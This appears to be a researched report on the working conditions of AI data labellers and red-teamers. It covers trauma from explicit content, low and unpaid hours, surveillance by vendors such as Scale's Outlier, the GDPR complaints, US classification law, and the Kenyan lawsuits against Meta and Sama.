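A quota of 250 passages a shift gives a labeller just over two minutes for each, while a quota of 70 gives her nearly eight. Most adults need about four minutes to read 1,000 words, and some passages were well over that length. The higher quota would help explain the dispute over counselling. All four employees said that sessions were rare because of the pressure to be productive. Even if a therapist was available at any time, a labeller with that quota may not have had time to leave her desk.

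OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health provision. Its "previous understanding" had been that Sama limited workers' exposure to explicit content, trained them specially for it and let them opt out without penalty, but OpenAI apparently had no reliable way to check. Labellers could also find it hard to get guidance on the labels themselves. One asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if the victim of a rape later seemed to take part willingly. The document containing her question shows no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

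In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images, and OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents each. A billing document lists some under "C4", OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said its agreement had not mentioned illegal content, and that OpenAI sent instructions naming illegal categories only after the work had begun. OpenAI said it had never intended anyone to collect C4 material. It first confirmed that the batch included C4 images, but later said it had not opened the images and could not confirm whether any were C4. OpenAI may only have been repeating Sama's categories the first time.

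Within weeks, Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. The timing fits both explanations, because TIME published its investigation of Sama's Facebook moderators in the same month, and three days later Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the OpenAI work would end. OpenAI said the shortened contracts were worth about $150,000. Most of the labellers moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One recalled that staff told management the work had helped them provide for their families. In January 2023, Sama announced that it would leave content moderation and language work.

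### Evidence of psychological harm

Most of the measurements come from social media moderators, who decide what content may stay online. In a study published in 2024, Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed commercial moderators and found that more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing material more often reported more distress and more secondary trauma, the symptoms people can develop from exposure to the suffering of others. The link with frequency suggests that the material caused the distress, but the researchers could not show this because they surveyed each person only once. They also could not reach people who had already quit, who may have been the worst affected.

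There is little evidence beyond testimony of how the work affects safety labellers. All four of the Sama employees described lasting mental scars, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Their accounts are specific and consistent, but four volunteers out of about three dozen workers cannot show how common the harm was. Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content* describes a January 2025 complaint on behalf of more than 100 contractors, six of whom gave detailed accounts. They alleged that reviewing and answering prompts about suicide, bestiality and violence against women and children had caused psychological trauma, including post-traumatic stress disorder in some cases. They also said that nobody had warned them and that they never received the counselling they were promised. Scale disputed the suit. It said that its safety projects involved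 some sensitive content but that it did not accept projects that might include child sexual abuse material.

The human rights group Equidem has also collected testimony, but from both moderators and data labellers, which makes it hard to separate the two jobs. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI replied that it had investigated and found no evidence for Equidem's claims. Remotasks, a Scale AI subsidiary, pointed to its safety measures, including a 24-hour anonymous hotline.

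Safety labellers probably face risks similar to those of moderators, since both groups read or watch such material for hours at a time. The size of the risk is much less certain. Video may be worse than text because it leaves less to the imagination, although the Sama employee's visions came from a written description. But many labellers work alone at home, whereas moderators more often have colleagues nearby. These differences could make the rate of harm among labellers higher or lower than Spence and colleagues found.

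Even less is known about people paid to attack models. They have to invent harmful requests, sometimes by imagining themselves as an abuser or a terrorist, and then read the responses. Sachin Pendse and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is a distinct strain, and looked to actors, therapists, conflict photographers and moderators for ways to manage it. They argued by analogy and did not measure harm. But Anthropic's researchers reported in 2022 that their 324 crowdworkers had generally enjoyed the work. Those workers could avoid topics they found too upsetting and stop if they hated the task, so their experience may be a poor guide to that of someone who has to spend months attacking a model on one assigned subject.

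### Which protections have evidence behind them

Researchers have most directly tested changes to how images appear on screen. In a Google study reported in 2019, Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishnan tested two changes with people reviewing real content. Showing images in greyscale improved the reviewers' emotional state, but blurring the whole image made the work difficult. In 2020, Anubrata Das, Brandon Dang and Matthew Lease tested six designs with Mechanical Turk workers. Designs that blurred an image and let the worker reveal parts of it reduced the emotional impact without making judgements slower or less accurate.

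This is good evidence for blurring, which is cheap, but both studies looked at short-term feelings and neither could show that it prevents trauma months later. Blurring also doesn't help with text, because Sama's labellers had to read a passage to judge it. The nearest equivalent for text is to have a model sort the obvious cases and send people only the doubtful ones, which reduces the volume but may leave a harder mix.

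Spence and colleagues' finding about frequency indirectly supports limits on exposure. Rotation is harder to assess. It spreads the same material over more people, which helps if heavy exposure does disproportionately more damage than light exposure. If every passage adds the same amount of harm, rotation shares the harm more fairly but does not reduce the total. A vendor could learn a good deal by comparing teams on different schedules and following their members for a year, including those who leave.

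The evidence for counselling in this setting is weak, even though companies often cite it. The Sama dispute suggests that a company can offer sessions and still set quotas that keep people from attending. In Spence and colleagues' survey, the link between exposure and distress was weaker among moderators who had supportive colleagues and heard that their work mattered. This association doesn't show that such support reduces distress, and the support would be difficult to reproduce for contractors who never meet.

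A right to refuse work is harder to use when refusing lowers a worker's pay. At Sama, most labellers who moved to other work lost the monthly bonus for explicit material, which made up more than a quarter of a junior labeller's salary and bonus combined. OpenAI had believed that workers could opt out without penalty. A vendor can avoid this loss of pay by offering the same rate for the alternative task, though it then has to find another way to reward people who take the harder job. Remotasks' hotline and Sama's therapists deal with harm that has already begun, while a usable right to refuse lets workers act earlier.

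### Pay and unpaid time

Sama's wages are among the lowest on record, but low pay is common in this market. AFP reported that the French sociologist Antonio Casilli, whose research group DiPLab studies data work in several countries, found that labellers are generally between 18 and 30 and earn little for their level of education. In testimony for a Spanish inquiry into democracy at work, Casilli (2025) cited pay as low as $1.34 an hour in Kenya. That may refer to the same OpenAI project, so it only weakly confirms Perrigo's figures. According to SOMO, the news site Equal Times found Scale AI workers in the Philippines who said they earned less than the legal minimum and had no health insurance or paid leave. They labelled data for Google's self-driving cars, which is not human feedback, although the same company organised the work.

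GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) explains that people in South Asia, Southeast Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa accept such terms because jobs are scarce, youth unemployment is high and legal protection is weak. A labeller with few alternatives cannot easily hold out for better pay, even when her work is valuable to the developer.

The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) has the most detailed figures for the United States. The Alphabet Workers Union, which is part of CWA, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 for the report. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer.

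Waiting reduces these earnings further. Two thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid for this time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns $11.76 for each hour at the computer. The unpaid share may be larger elsewhere. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes an estimate that about 34 per cent of working time on one platform was unpaid.

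Even if the American survey's 160 respondents were a random sample, some percentages would be uncertain by about eight points either way, and nobody has a register of data workers from which to draw such a sample. A union that campaigns for these workers is also likely to reach discontented ones more easily. Communications Workers of America concludes that conditions in the United States resemble those in poorer countries. The comparison is fair for insecurity and unpaid waiting, but $15 an hour is about ten times what Sama's labellers took home, even if it buys much less in America than in Kenya.

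Some of the findings also bear on the quality of the labels, so a developer has reason to worry about them even if it has no interest in the workers' welfare. Among respondents whose tasks came with an expected completion time, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work, and 87 per cent of all respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

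Experts earn far more. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors over $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, although the work is unevenly distributed. But the work is still insecure. The communications expert Bianet calls Victoria, who described shorter task times and a tripled workforce, also lost pay for any task that ran over time. Her billable time fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her final two weeks, and she spent much of the rest refreshing her screen, unpaid. Deniz, a consultant for the Russian company Yandex, had worked on one project for two years when he and about 30 colleagues learned by email that it was over.

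These two anonymous accounts cannot show how often projects end this way. But the incentive behind Victoria's experience applies to any platform that doesn't pay people to wait. Such a platform can recruit many more people than it has work for at almost no cost, and the client gets its tasks done immediately, while the contractors lose hours to waiting. Bianet also cites researchers at Utrecht University who link unpredictable work to distress and burnout. They mainly studied low-paid crowdworkers doing simpler tasks, so applying their findings to experts is an inference, but it suggests that labelling can do psychological harm even when the content is innocuous.

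### What flexibility is worth

Many labellers choose this work because they can do it at home, around another job, an illness or children. The union's own American report recognises that workers value flexible and accessible work, and Bianet reports that some experts thrive on it. Not everyone on a platform is a frustrated employee, and a lawyer who labels for ten hours a month to supplement a salary may be happy with terms that would ruin someone who depends on the income.

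The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* reports Scale's position that contributors know the rate before they accept a task, and that rates reflect skills, project and location. This answers a complaint about hidden rates but not the complaint about hours, since a contributor can know what a task pays without knowing how many tasks she will get next week.

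*Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) cites a report accusing Scale's platform Outlier of attracting people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work. "You work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available," Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for two years at DiPLab, told Reuters (*Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, The Straits Times). Workers told him of bonuses of $100 to $200 for finishing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Such bonuses reward speed rather than care, since even without sleep a worker would have only about seven minutes per task.

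### How vendors monitor labellers

Vendors have reason to monitor people they never meet. Spammers removed from Scale's work for Google hid their location to get back in, and a customer who pays for a doctor's judgement needs to know that a doctor gave it. Identity checks deal with impostors and shared accounts, and screen recording can reveal a labeller who copies every task into a chatbot.

An outside company, Persona, runs Outlier's identity checks, which require an identity document and a video of the worker's face. Outlier's screen monitoring is separate. According to Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je*, terms Outlier published in August 2026 provide for a screenshot about once a minute on certain projects, and in some cases video. Outlier warns that the recordings may capture private messages or information about other people. The monitoring runs only during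 work sessions on those projects. Scale says that contributors opt in and switch the tool on themselves, but someone who declines presumably cannot work on the project. The collected material can also be stolen, as happened when a breach at Mercor exposed screenshots and facial data.

Monitoring may itself be stressful. Bianet cites research by the American Psychological Association in which monitored employees were nearly twice as likely to report that their job harmed their mental health. Part of that gap may be because employers are more likely to monitor stressful jobs.

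Automated checks can also end someone's income. On Victoria's project, people worried openly that one badly rated task or a missed midnight update would get them removed. AlgorithmWatch interviewed an Outlier worker in India who had earned roughly $20 to $30 when he received an email accusing him of breaching policy and his account was suspended. He received no proper explanation and no pay. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions. It is unclear whether software or a person decided to suspend him, and he had no obvious way to find out.

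### noyb's complaints against Outlier

On 27 October 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb describes Outlier as a platform of more than 900,000 nominally freelance workers and accuses it of violating their right to data protection through invasive tracking and compulsory biometric checks. DiPLab, the French association Intérêt à Agir and the technical group Reversing.Works collaborated on the case.

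Two GDPR complaints against Scale AI went to the Austrian regulator and one each to those of France, Italy and the Netherlands. Each complaint concerns one worker, whom noyb represents. Scale has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). Several regulators will therefore consider similar facts and could reach different conclusions.

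noyb's first grievance is tracking. Its technical analysis found tools from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, among others, running while people worked. According to Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français*, noyb says they sent the worker's IP address, unique identifiers and the page being viewed every few seconds. Reuters, which saw the complaints, counted up to 19 trackers, some of which recorded keystrokes and mouse movements. DiPLab found that someone could use the resulting file to replay a whole work session as a video. These findings come from the sessions the investigators examined, as Social Mag's *IA : cinq plaintes en Europe visent la surveillance des travailleurs d’Outlier* points out, and do not amount to an audit of every account. Centrum.cz adds that sending data to an advertising company does not prove that anyone used it for advertising.

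The second grievance concerns Persona's face checks. According to noyb, the checks are disproportionate and workers had to repeat them without explanation. The third concerns four workers who asked Scale for their own data between December 2025 and May 2026 and, according to the complaints, received no answer.

Scale called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices to workers, who must consent to them, and that it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. It also said it does not sell workers' personal data to third parties or use it to train customers' models.

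This reply is strong on identity checks, given Scale's history with impostors, though it does not settle how often the checks need to happen. It is much weaker on tracking, because a LinkedIn or TikTok tracker does not obviously help to catch spammers, and a company can share data without selling it. Consent is also doubtful, because European law requires people to give it freely, and a worker who must agree before earning anything has little freedom to refuse. These are still allegations, and regulators had not established any wrongdoing when Popular AI (2026) reviewed the case on 3 November in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*.

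noyb has asked the regulators to fine Scale and to examine how Outlier assigns tasks. For a labeller who has lost her account, the unanswered data requests may matter more than the trackers, because her file could contain the ratings, flags and failed checks behind the decision. The French complainant asked Outlier for his data in February 2026 and Persona in May. Social Mag reports that all he received was an acknowledgement from Persona.

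## Contracts, dismissals and court cases

A labeller who loses her account or whose health suffers will usually seek a remedy from the vendor that hired her, even if another company wrote her instructions. Whether she can also seek one from the developer depends partly on two contracts: the vendor's terms, which bind her directly, and the agreement between the vendor and the developer, which she will probably never see.

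### What the developer and the vendor promise each other

Developers rarely publish these agreements, but outsourcing contracts tend to contain the same main terms.

| Term | What it usually does | Its weakness in labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Describes the work, volume, price and deadline | The guideline may change every week |
| Acceptance | Gives the developer time to test a batch and reject it | A shared mistake may surface months later |
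| Audit rights | Let the developer inspect records or offices | The developer need not use them |
| Indemnity | Makes the vendor repay the developer for certain losses, such as workers' claims | It is worth only what the vendor can pay |
| Termination | Lets the developer leave, often without giving a reason | The vendor's workers bear much of the cost |

The quarrel between OpenAI and Sama over illegal images concerned the specification, since Sama said that their agreement had not mentioned such content.

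Some buyers add standards for the treatment of workers. Amazon told Silva that its supply chain standards apply to all its suppliers and require safe conditions and respectful treatment. But labellers would struggle to enforce such standards in an American court. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), employees of Walmart's foreign suppliers sued over breaches of the code of conduct in its supply contracts. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because Walmart had reserved the right to inspect the factories but had not promised to do so. A developer could give labellers the right to enforce the standards by saying so in the contract, but few buyers would volunteer to do this because it invites lawsuits.

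Buyers' checks on labelling vendors often protect the buyer. According to Silva, Amazon says in its promotional material that it screens the labelling vendors on its cloud marketplace for cybersecurity, technology controls and employee non-disclosure agreements. She found no indication that Amazon also screens them for labour conditions.

The developer's strongest power is probably the right to leave. Meta's investment in Scale AI prompted Google to cut ties with the company in 2025. Google had reportedly accounted for $150 million of Scale's revenue, around a fifth of the total. Other customers left too, and a month later Scale announced it would cut 200 employees and 500 contractors. Scale told Silva there was no evidence linking Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities.

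### What the labeller signs

Amazon's published agreement for Mechanical Turk treats the worker as an independent contractor of the customer who posts the task, and lets that customer reject unsatisfactory work. Silva describes this as a general risk of such platforms, where people get paid only if the client approves the result. Scale defends contractor status by saying that its contributors choose when and how much they work.

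A platform's terms usually also include a duty of confidentiality, and often an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A class-action waiver stops people from combining their claims. Silva cites a 2024 investigation by Intercept Brasil, which found that one platform used by Google made workers give up collective legal action.

The waiver matters because most individual claims are small. Suppose a platform should have paid a labeller for eight hours of waiting a week at $15 an hour. After three months it owes her $1,560, which is too little to interest most lawyers. If 5,000 labellers could bring the same claim together, it would be worth $7.8 million.

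The US Supreme Court upheld such waivers for employees in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018). Workers have found two partial ways around them. Lawyers can file thousands of individual arbitrations at once, and the company typically has to pay a fee for each. In 2020 a federal judge ordered DoorDash, the delivery company, to arbitrate individually with more than 5,000 couriers. In California, an employee can also sue on the state's behalf for penalties covering her colleagues. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that she can pursue those penalties in court even if she must arbitrate her own claim. Only employees can use this second route, so a labeller would first have to show that the platform had misclassified her as a contractor.

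### When American law treats a labeller as an employee

American courts decide whether a worker is a contractor by looking at how the work is actually done, and the label in her contract does not settle the question. The test depends on which law she relies on.

The federal Fair Labor Standards Act gives employees a minimum wage of $7.25 an hour and extra pay for overtime. To decide who is an employee, courts ask whether, as a matter of economic reality, the worker depends on the company or is in business for herself. They weigh the company's control, the worker's chances of profit or loss through her own decisions, her investment and skill, how permanent the relationship is, and how central her work is to the business. A labeller who chooses her own hours looks like a contractor on one part of this test, but she usually can't set her price, hire help or find her own customers, which makes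 her look more like an employee.

The Labor Department's interpretation of the test changes with each administration. Its 2021 rule gave most weight to control and the chance of profit or loss, while its 2024 rule listed six factors without ranking them. In May 2025 the department told its investigators to stop applying the 2024 rule. Courts don't have to follow the department, and workers can sue without it, so the courts' older test is a more stable guide.

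California makes it harder to classify people as contractors. Under its "ABC" test, which the state's supreme court adopted in *Dynamex* (2018) and legislators later extended, a worker is an employee unless the company proves all of the following:

- **A.** The worker is free from its control, both under the contract and in practice.
- **B.** The work lies outside the company's usual business.
- **C.** The worker has an established independent business of the same kind.

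Part B is a serious problem for a vendor whose business is selling labels. The vendor could argue that it runs a marketplace where labellers sell to its customers, but that is hard to defend if it trains, tests and removes the labellers. Among the exceptions is one for licensed lawyers practising their profession, who are subject to an older and more flexible test, but it is doubtful that writing rubrics counts as practising law.

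These tests determine whether a worker is an employee. Whether the vendor and the developer both employ her, which lawyers call joint employment, is a separate question.

| Area of law | What points to the client as an employer |
|---|---|
| Federal wage law | Power to hire and fire, supervision of work or schedules, control over pay, keeping of employment records |
| Federal union law | Substantial, direct and immediate control over essential terms such as pay, hiring or supervision |
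| California wage law | Control over wages, hours or working conditions, or knowingly allowing the work when it could prevent it |

In US union law, the National Labor Relations Board's 2020 joint-employer rule stayed in force after a federal court in Texas struck down a broader replacement in March 2024.

Writing a guideline and rejecting bad labels probably doesn't make a developer an employer under any of these tests, because any buyer may specify what it wants and check the result. A developer that sets the minutes per task, approves individual labellers and orders the vendor to remove some of them is much closer to being one. Developers therefore have an incentive to leave schedules and counselling to the vendor, because intervening to protect labellers weakens their defence. Auditing a vendor's pay, however, is unlikely to make a developer an employer.

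Section 2810.3 of California's Labor Code makes a business share liability for the wages of workers supplied by a labour contractor. But it covers only work on the business's premises or worksite, so it probably excludes most people who label from home or from a vendor's office. US federal wage law excludes work done entirely in a foreign country.

### Claims against Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor

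American contractors have used these rules mainly against vendors. In December 2024 a former contractor sued Scale AI in California, alleging that it had misclassified and underpaid its workers, and another suit followed in January 2025. In May 2025 a contractor brought a similar case against Surge AI that included a claim for unpaid training. Mercor has also faced claims over its contractors' status. All of these claims are the workers' allegations.

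TechCrunch reported in May 2025 that the Labor Department had dropped its investigation into whether Scale complied with federal wage law. The decision ended the chance of a public finding from the investigation, but it does not show that Scale obeyed the law or prevent workers from suing.

Winning employee status could help a labeller's wage claim but limit an injury claim like the one contractors filed against Scale in January 2025 for psychological harm. An employee hurt at work in California normally claims through workers' compensation, which pays without proof of fault but bars most lawsuits against the employer. A contractor lacks that insurance and can sue for negligence, but must prove that the company failed in its duty and caused the injury.

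In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims of psychological harm from American content moderators, most of whom worked for outsourcing firms. The settlement covered about 11,250 people, an average of roughly $4,600 each before legal fees. Facebook did not admit wrongdoing and the settlement set no legal precedent, but it shows that outsourced workers can get compensation from the client by suing.

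### Google and its suppliers' raters

In 2023, Appen's US raters working for Google won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after complaints and organising with the Alphabet Workers Union. About a year later, Google ended Appen's contract. Google told the Guardian that it wanted to improve efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers. The union warned of a "devastating impact" on subcontractors. Appen cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 direct employees. According to Silva, outsiders don't know how many contributors lost work.

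Google had given another reason for leaving, and the order of events does not prove that it left because of the rise. Even so, raters elsewhere may conclude that a 45 per cent rise is risky when their employer's largest customer can leave.

Silva cites reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic workers improving Gemini lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions. Wired reported that the firm had laid off more than 200 contractors in August and that at least two had complained to the labour board of unfair dismissal. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed the workers and were responsible for their working conditions. American law protects employees who discuss pay together, so the reason for each dismissal matters. A complaint to the board begins an inquiry but does not establish that a dismissal was unlawful.

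The closest case on whether Google is a joint employer involved workers who managed content for YouTube Music and were employed in Texas by the outsourcing firm Cognizant. In 2023 the labour board treated Google as their joint employer, after a regional official found that it directly controlled their supervision, benefits and hours. Google refused to bargain and appealed. The contract with Cognizant had ended by the time a federal appeals court ruled in January 2025, so the court declared the dispute moot and set aside the board's order. The case leaves no binding ruling for Gemini's raters, and it shows that a client can contest joint-employer status until the contract expires and the dispute becomes moot.

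### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Kenyan courts have gone further than American courts on whether a client can be held responsible for its vendor's workers. The Kenyan cases concern Facebook's content moderators rather than chatbot data labellers, but they are relevant to safety labelling because Sama did both kinds of work in Nairobi, with similar material and a similar division of duties between client and vendor.

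Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. His allegations include human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union-busting. In a second case, filed in March 2023, a larger group of moderators alleged unfair dismissal after Meta moved the work from Sama to another contractor, Majorel. They say they lost their jobs for organising a union and that Meta told Majorel not to hire them. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta replied that the court had no power over a company not based in Kenya and that Meta did not employ the moderators.

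Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, sets out most of the rulings below.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 6 February 2023 | The labour court keeps Meta in Motaung's case |
| April 2023 | The labour court accepts jurisdiction over the group's dismissal claims |
| 2 June 2023 | In interim orders, the court tells Sama to keep paying the moderators and Meta to provide medical and psychological care |
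| 7 December 2023 | The court refuses to hold Meta in contempt |
| 23 January 2024 | The court lets Motaung serve papers on Meta abroad |
| 20 September 2024 | The Court of Appeal rejects Meta's appeals |

In the February ruling, the judge relied partly on the fact that Meta offers its products and earns advertising revenue in Kenya. In the group's case, a judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used its software to review posts. That reasoning would apply readily to labellers who work in a developer's own system, but less readily to those who use a vendor's. The judge gave it before any trial, so Meta can still contest it.

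Obulutsa, Ross and Potter (2023) reported in *Kenya* that mediation held that year had collapsed by 16 October. The campaign group Foxglove, which supports the moderators, blamed Meta and Sama.

Reports disagree about the date of the appeal ruling. News Ghana's *Meta Ends Sama Contract, Leaving Over 1,100 Kenyan Workers Jobless* places it weeks before April 2026. Business Day's *Inside Kenya's hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026) dates it to 20 September 2024, and several other accounts also date it to that month.

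Sources also differ on the number of claimants, from 43 to 187. The group's case in December 2023 was officially named "Arendse & 182 others", which implies 183. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* calls the case heard in October 2026 "Kiana Monique and 184 Others", which implies 185, despite the 184 in the headline. The parties and claims match, so this is probably the same dispute with a slightly different list of claimants. The figure of 43 may come from the number of claimants the lawyer Mercy Mutemi represented at one stage, according to DW's *Kenya*. About 185 is a reasonable estimate.

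The sum is less certain. News Ghana and TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* both report that the moderators are claiming $1.6 billion. Nothias attributes the figure to a third case, in which two Ethiopian researchers and a Kenyan rights group want a fund for victims of hateful content on Facebook. Foxglove's *Constitutional Petition Abrham Another V Meta* (2022) reproduces the petition in that case, which names Meta as the only respondent. Mutemi also led that case, so the claims could easily be confused. Divided among 185 moderators, $1.6 billion would come to about $8.6 million each, so Nothias's account is more plausible.

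More than four years after Motaung sued, no court has decided whether his allegations are true. Capital News' *Kenya* (2026) reported in February that the court had postponed a ruling in both of the moderators' cases, which delayed the trial. The group's case was before the labour court again on 19 October. So far the claimants have won some temporary orders and the right to sue Meta in Kenya, but no damages.

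### A law about who answers

Kenya's politicians may change the rules before the court cases end. A bill published in November 2024, less than two months after the appeal ruling, would make outsourcing firms responsible for their employees' claims. According to *Legal Alert*, a summary of the bill as introduced by the law firm Spencer West, outsourcing firms could no longer defend themselves by arguing that somebody else had benefited from the work.

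That December, President William Ruto disclosed that Sama had asked him for help with the lawsuits. According to Business Day, he said "we have changed the law", though the bill was still before parliament. Business groups wanted the outsourcing firm to bear most of the responsibility, while tech workers wanted it to extend also to the companies that control or benefit from the work. The National Assembly passed the amendments on 19 August 2026, and they were awaiting Ruto's assent in late September.

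Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) concludes that the changes do not help Sama and in effect free Meta and other clients from liability. This may be right about the purpose of the changes, but it goes further than the clause Spencer West describes, which takes a defence away from the vendor without expressly giving one to the client. A court could hold both liable, or find that parliament intended only the vendor to be liable. New laws also do not usually decide disputes about earlier events.

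The bill could also help some labellers. In allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), the majority leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, says it would recognise remote outsourcing workers as employees. But Kipruto reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that gig workers want three clauses amended because they think these favour foreign investors over local workers.

### Meta leaves and Sama closes

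On 16 April 2026, Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi after Meta ended a major contract. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* links the contract to data annotation, including work for Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. Some reports describe the workers as content moderators, although Sama had said in 2023 that it was leaving content moderation.

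Meta said it ended the contract because Sama did not meet its standards. Sama said that client programmes evolve, that it had tried to change Meta's mind, and that its staff received living wages, medical benefits and on-site counselling. The timing suggests that a privacy scandal may also have been a reason. Swedish newspapers had recently reported that workers in Nairobi were reviewing intimate footage from the glasses, and Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed an investigation on 31 March. HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) mentions speculation that Meta was distancing itself from the scandal, but offers no direct evidence of Meta's motive.

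If Sama did fall short, losing the contract was a real penalty, but its staff suffered most of it. According to TechCabal, most of the 1,108 workers were on the contract that Meta ended, so they probably included people who had to watch the footage. Kenyan law entitles redundant employees to severance pay of at least 15 days' wages for each completed year, so someone with three years' service would receive about six weeks' pay. A developer that wants to punish a vendor but not its workers could pay for a longer transition or require the next vendor to offer the workers jobs.

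Seven months later, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. Sama blamed the lawsuits in a letter to creditors. They were presumably expensive, but losing a contract that employed more than 1,100 people probably hurt the company too. On 17 November, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, was calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

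### What an insolvent vendor can still pay

If a company closes without enough money to pay its debts, its creditors are paid in a set order. Lenders with security over particular assets usually have first claim on those assets. The costs of the process and recent unpaid wages, up to a legal limit, typically come next. A labeller suing for psychological injury generally ranks with the ordinary creditors, who are paid after these groups, and she may need a court's permission to continue her case.

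Suppose a vendor has $1 million left after paying its secured lenders. Costs and priority wages take $200,000, and the remaining creditors have claims totalling $8 million. Each receives 10% of what they are owed, so a labeller with a $50,000 award gets $5,000. The payout could be lower if the claim is against a local subsidiary with few assets. Motaung's case, for example, names Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, a separate company from the San Francisco parent.

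The vendor's insolvency gives claimants a much stronger reason to pursue a developer that may already be liable, and the developer could end up paying more, although the insolvency creates no new liability. If a court held the developer and the vendor each responsible for the full $50,000, the labeller could collect nearly all of it from the developer. The developer could then claim under the vendor's indemnity, but it would be an ordinary creditor too and would recover only ten cents on the dollar.

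If courts read Kenya's bill as making only the vendor liable, an injured labeller whose vendor is insolvent could win her case and collect almost nothing, while the client that set the work still benefits from it.

Developers can plan for a vendor's failure in the contract. They can require insurance for workers' injuries, which may still pay out after the vendor has failed, or hold back part of each payment until the vendor has paid its workers. They can also require the vendor to preserve its records of who saw what material and for how long. A psychological injury may take months to appear, and a labeller who falls ill after the vendor has closed will need those records to prove what she had to read.

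## Secrecy, leaks and public disclosure

A labeller who falls ill can ask for records of what she read only if she knows which companies hold them. Many labellers know little more than the name of the vendor that pays them.

### Who knows what

In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese news site ifeng describes how Katya, a writer who lost her work to ChatGPT, took a job training AI through Mercor. Katya is a pseudonym, used because she feared retaliation. She found the job through an advertisement by a company called Crossing Hurdles, signed a contract, and agreed to a background check and monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging other answers. Her managers referred to the buyer only as "the client", and nobody told her whose AI she was training or what the project was for. The project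 ended within days of her start. Futurism reports that Mercor generally doesn't give its experts this information.

Labellers who do know more are often unable to disclose it. Victoria, the communications expert whose hours fell sharply, did not give Bianet her real name because her contract had confidentiality clauses.

A labeller who doesn't know which developer the work is for cannot complain to that developer or hold it to its published standards. The other parties also lack some information.

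| | Labeller | Vendor | Developer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which developer is buying | Often doesn't know | Knows | Knows | Knows some names, mostly from the press |
| What the instructions are | Knows those for her own task | Knows, and may write some | Knows its own, perhaps not the vendor's | Rarely knows |
| Who did the work, and on what terms | Knows her own terms | Knows, except where it uses subcontractors | Knows what the vendor reports | Rarely knows |
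| What the labels did to the model | Doesn't know | Rarely knows | Knows in part | Sees only the finished product |

Chatbot users may not realise that a stranger could read what they type. Four contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots through Outlier and another platform, Alignerr, told Business Insider that they had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses. They said such details were more common on Meta's projects than on similar work for other companies (summarised in Smith, 2025). Four interviews are too few to show how often this happens. Personal details are fairly easy to screen for, and OpenAI was already removing them from prompts when it made InstructGPT.

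### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, though the reasons cover less than the companies actually withhold.

A labelling guideline is valuable to competitors because it shows which faults a developer is trying to fix and how the developer tells good answers from bad ones. But while the guideline is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a harmful answer came from a bad rule or from a labeller who broke a good one. The guideline's commercial value fades quickly, so a developer could publish it a year or two late and lose little. OpenAI published its full guideline for InstructGPT. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the documents of five large developers and found no other case.

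Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also means that only the test's owner can check the answer key for mistakes like those in Humanity's Last Exam.

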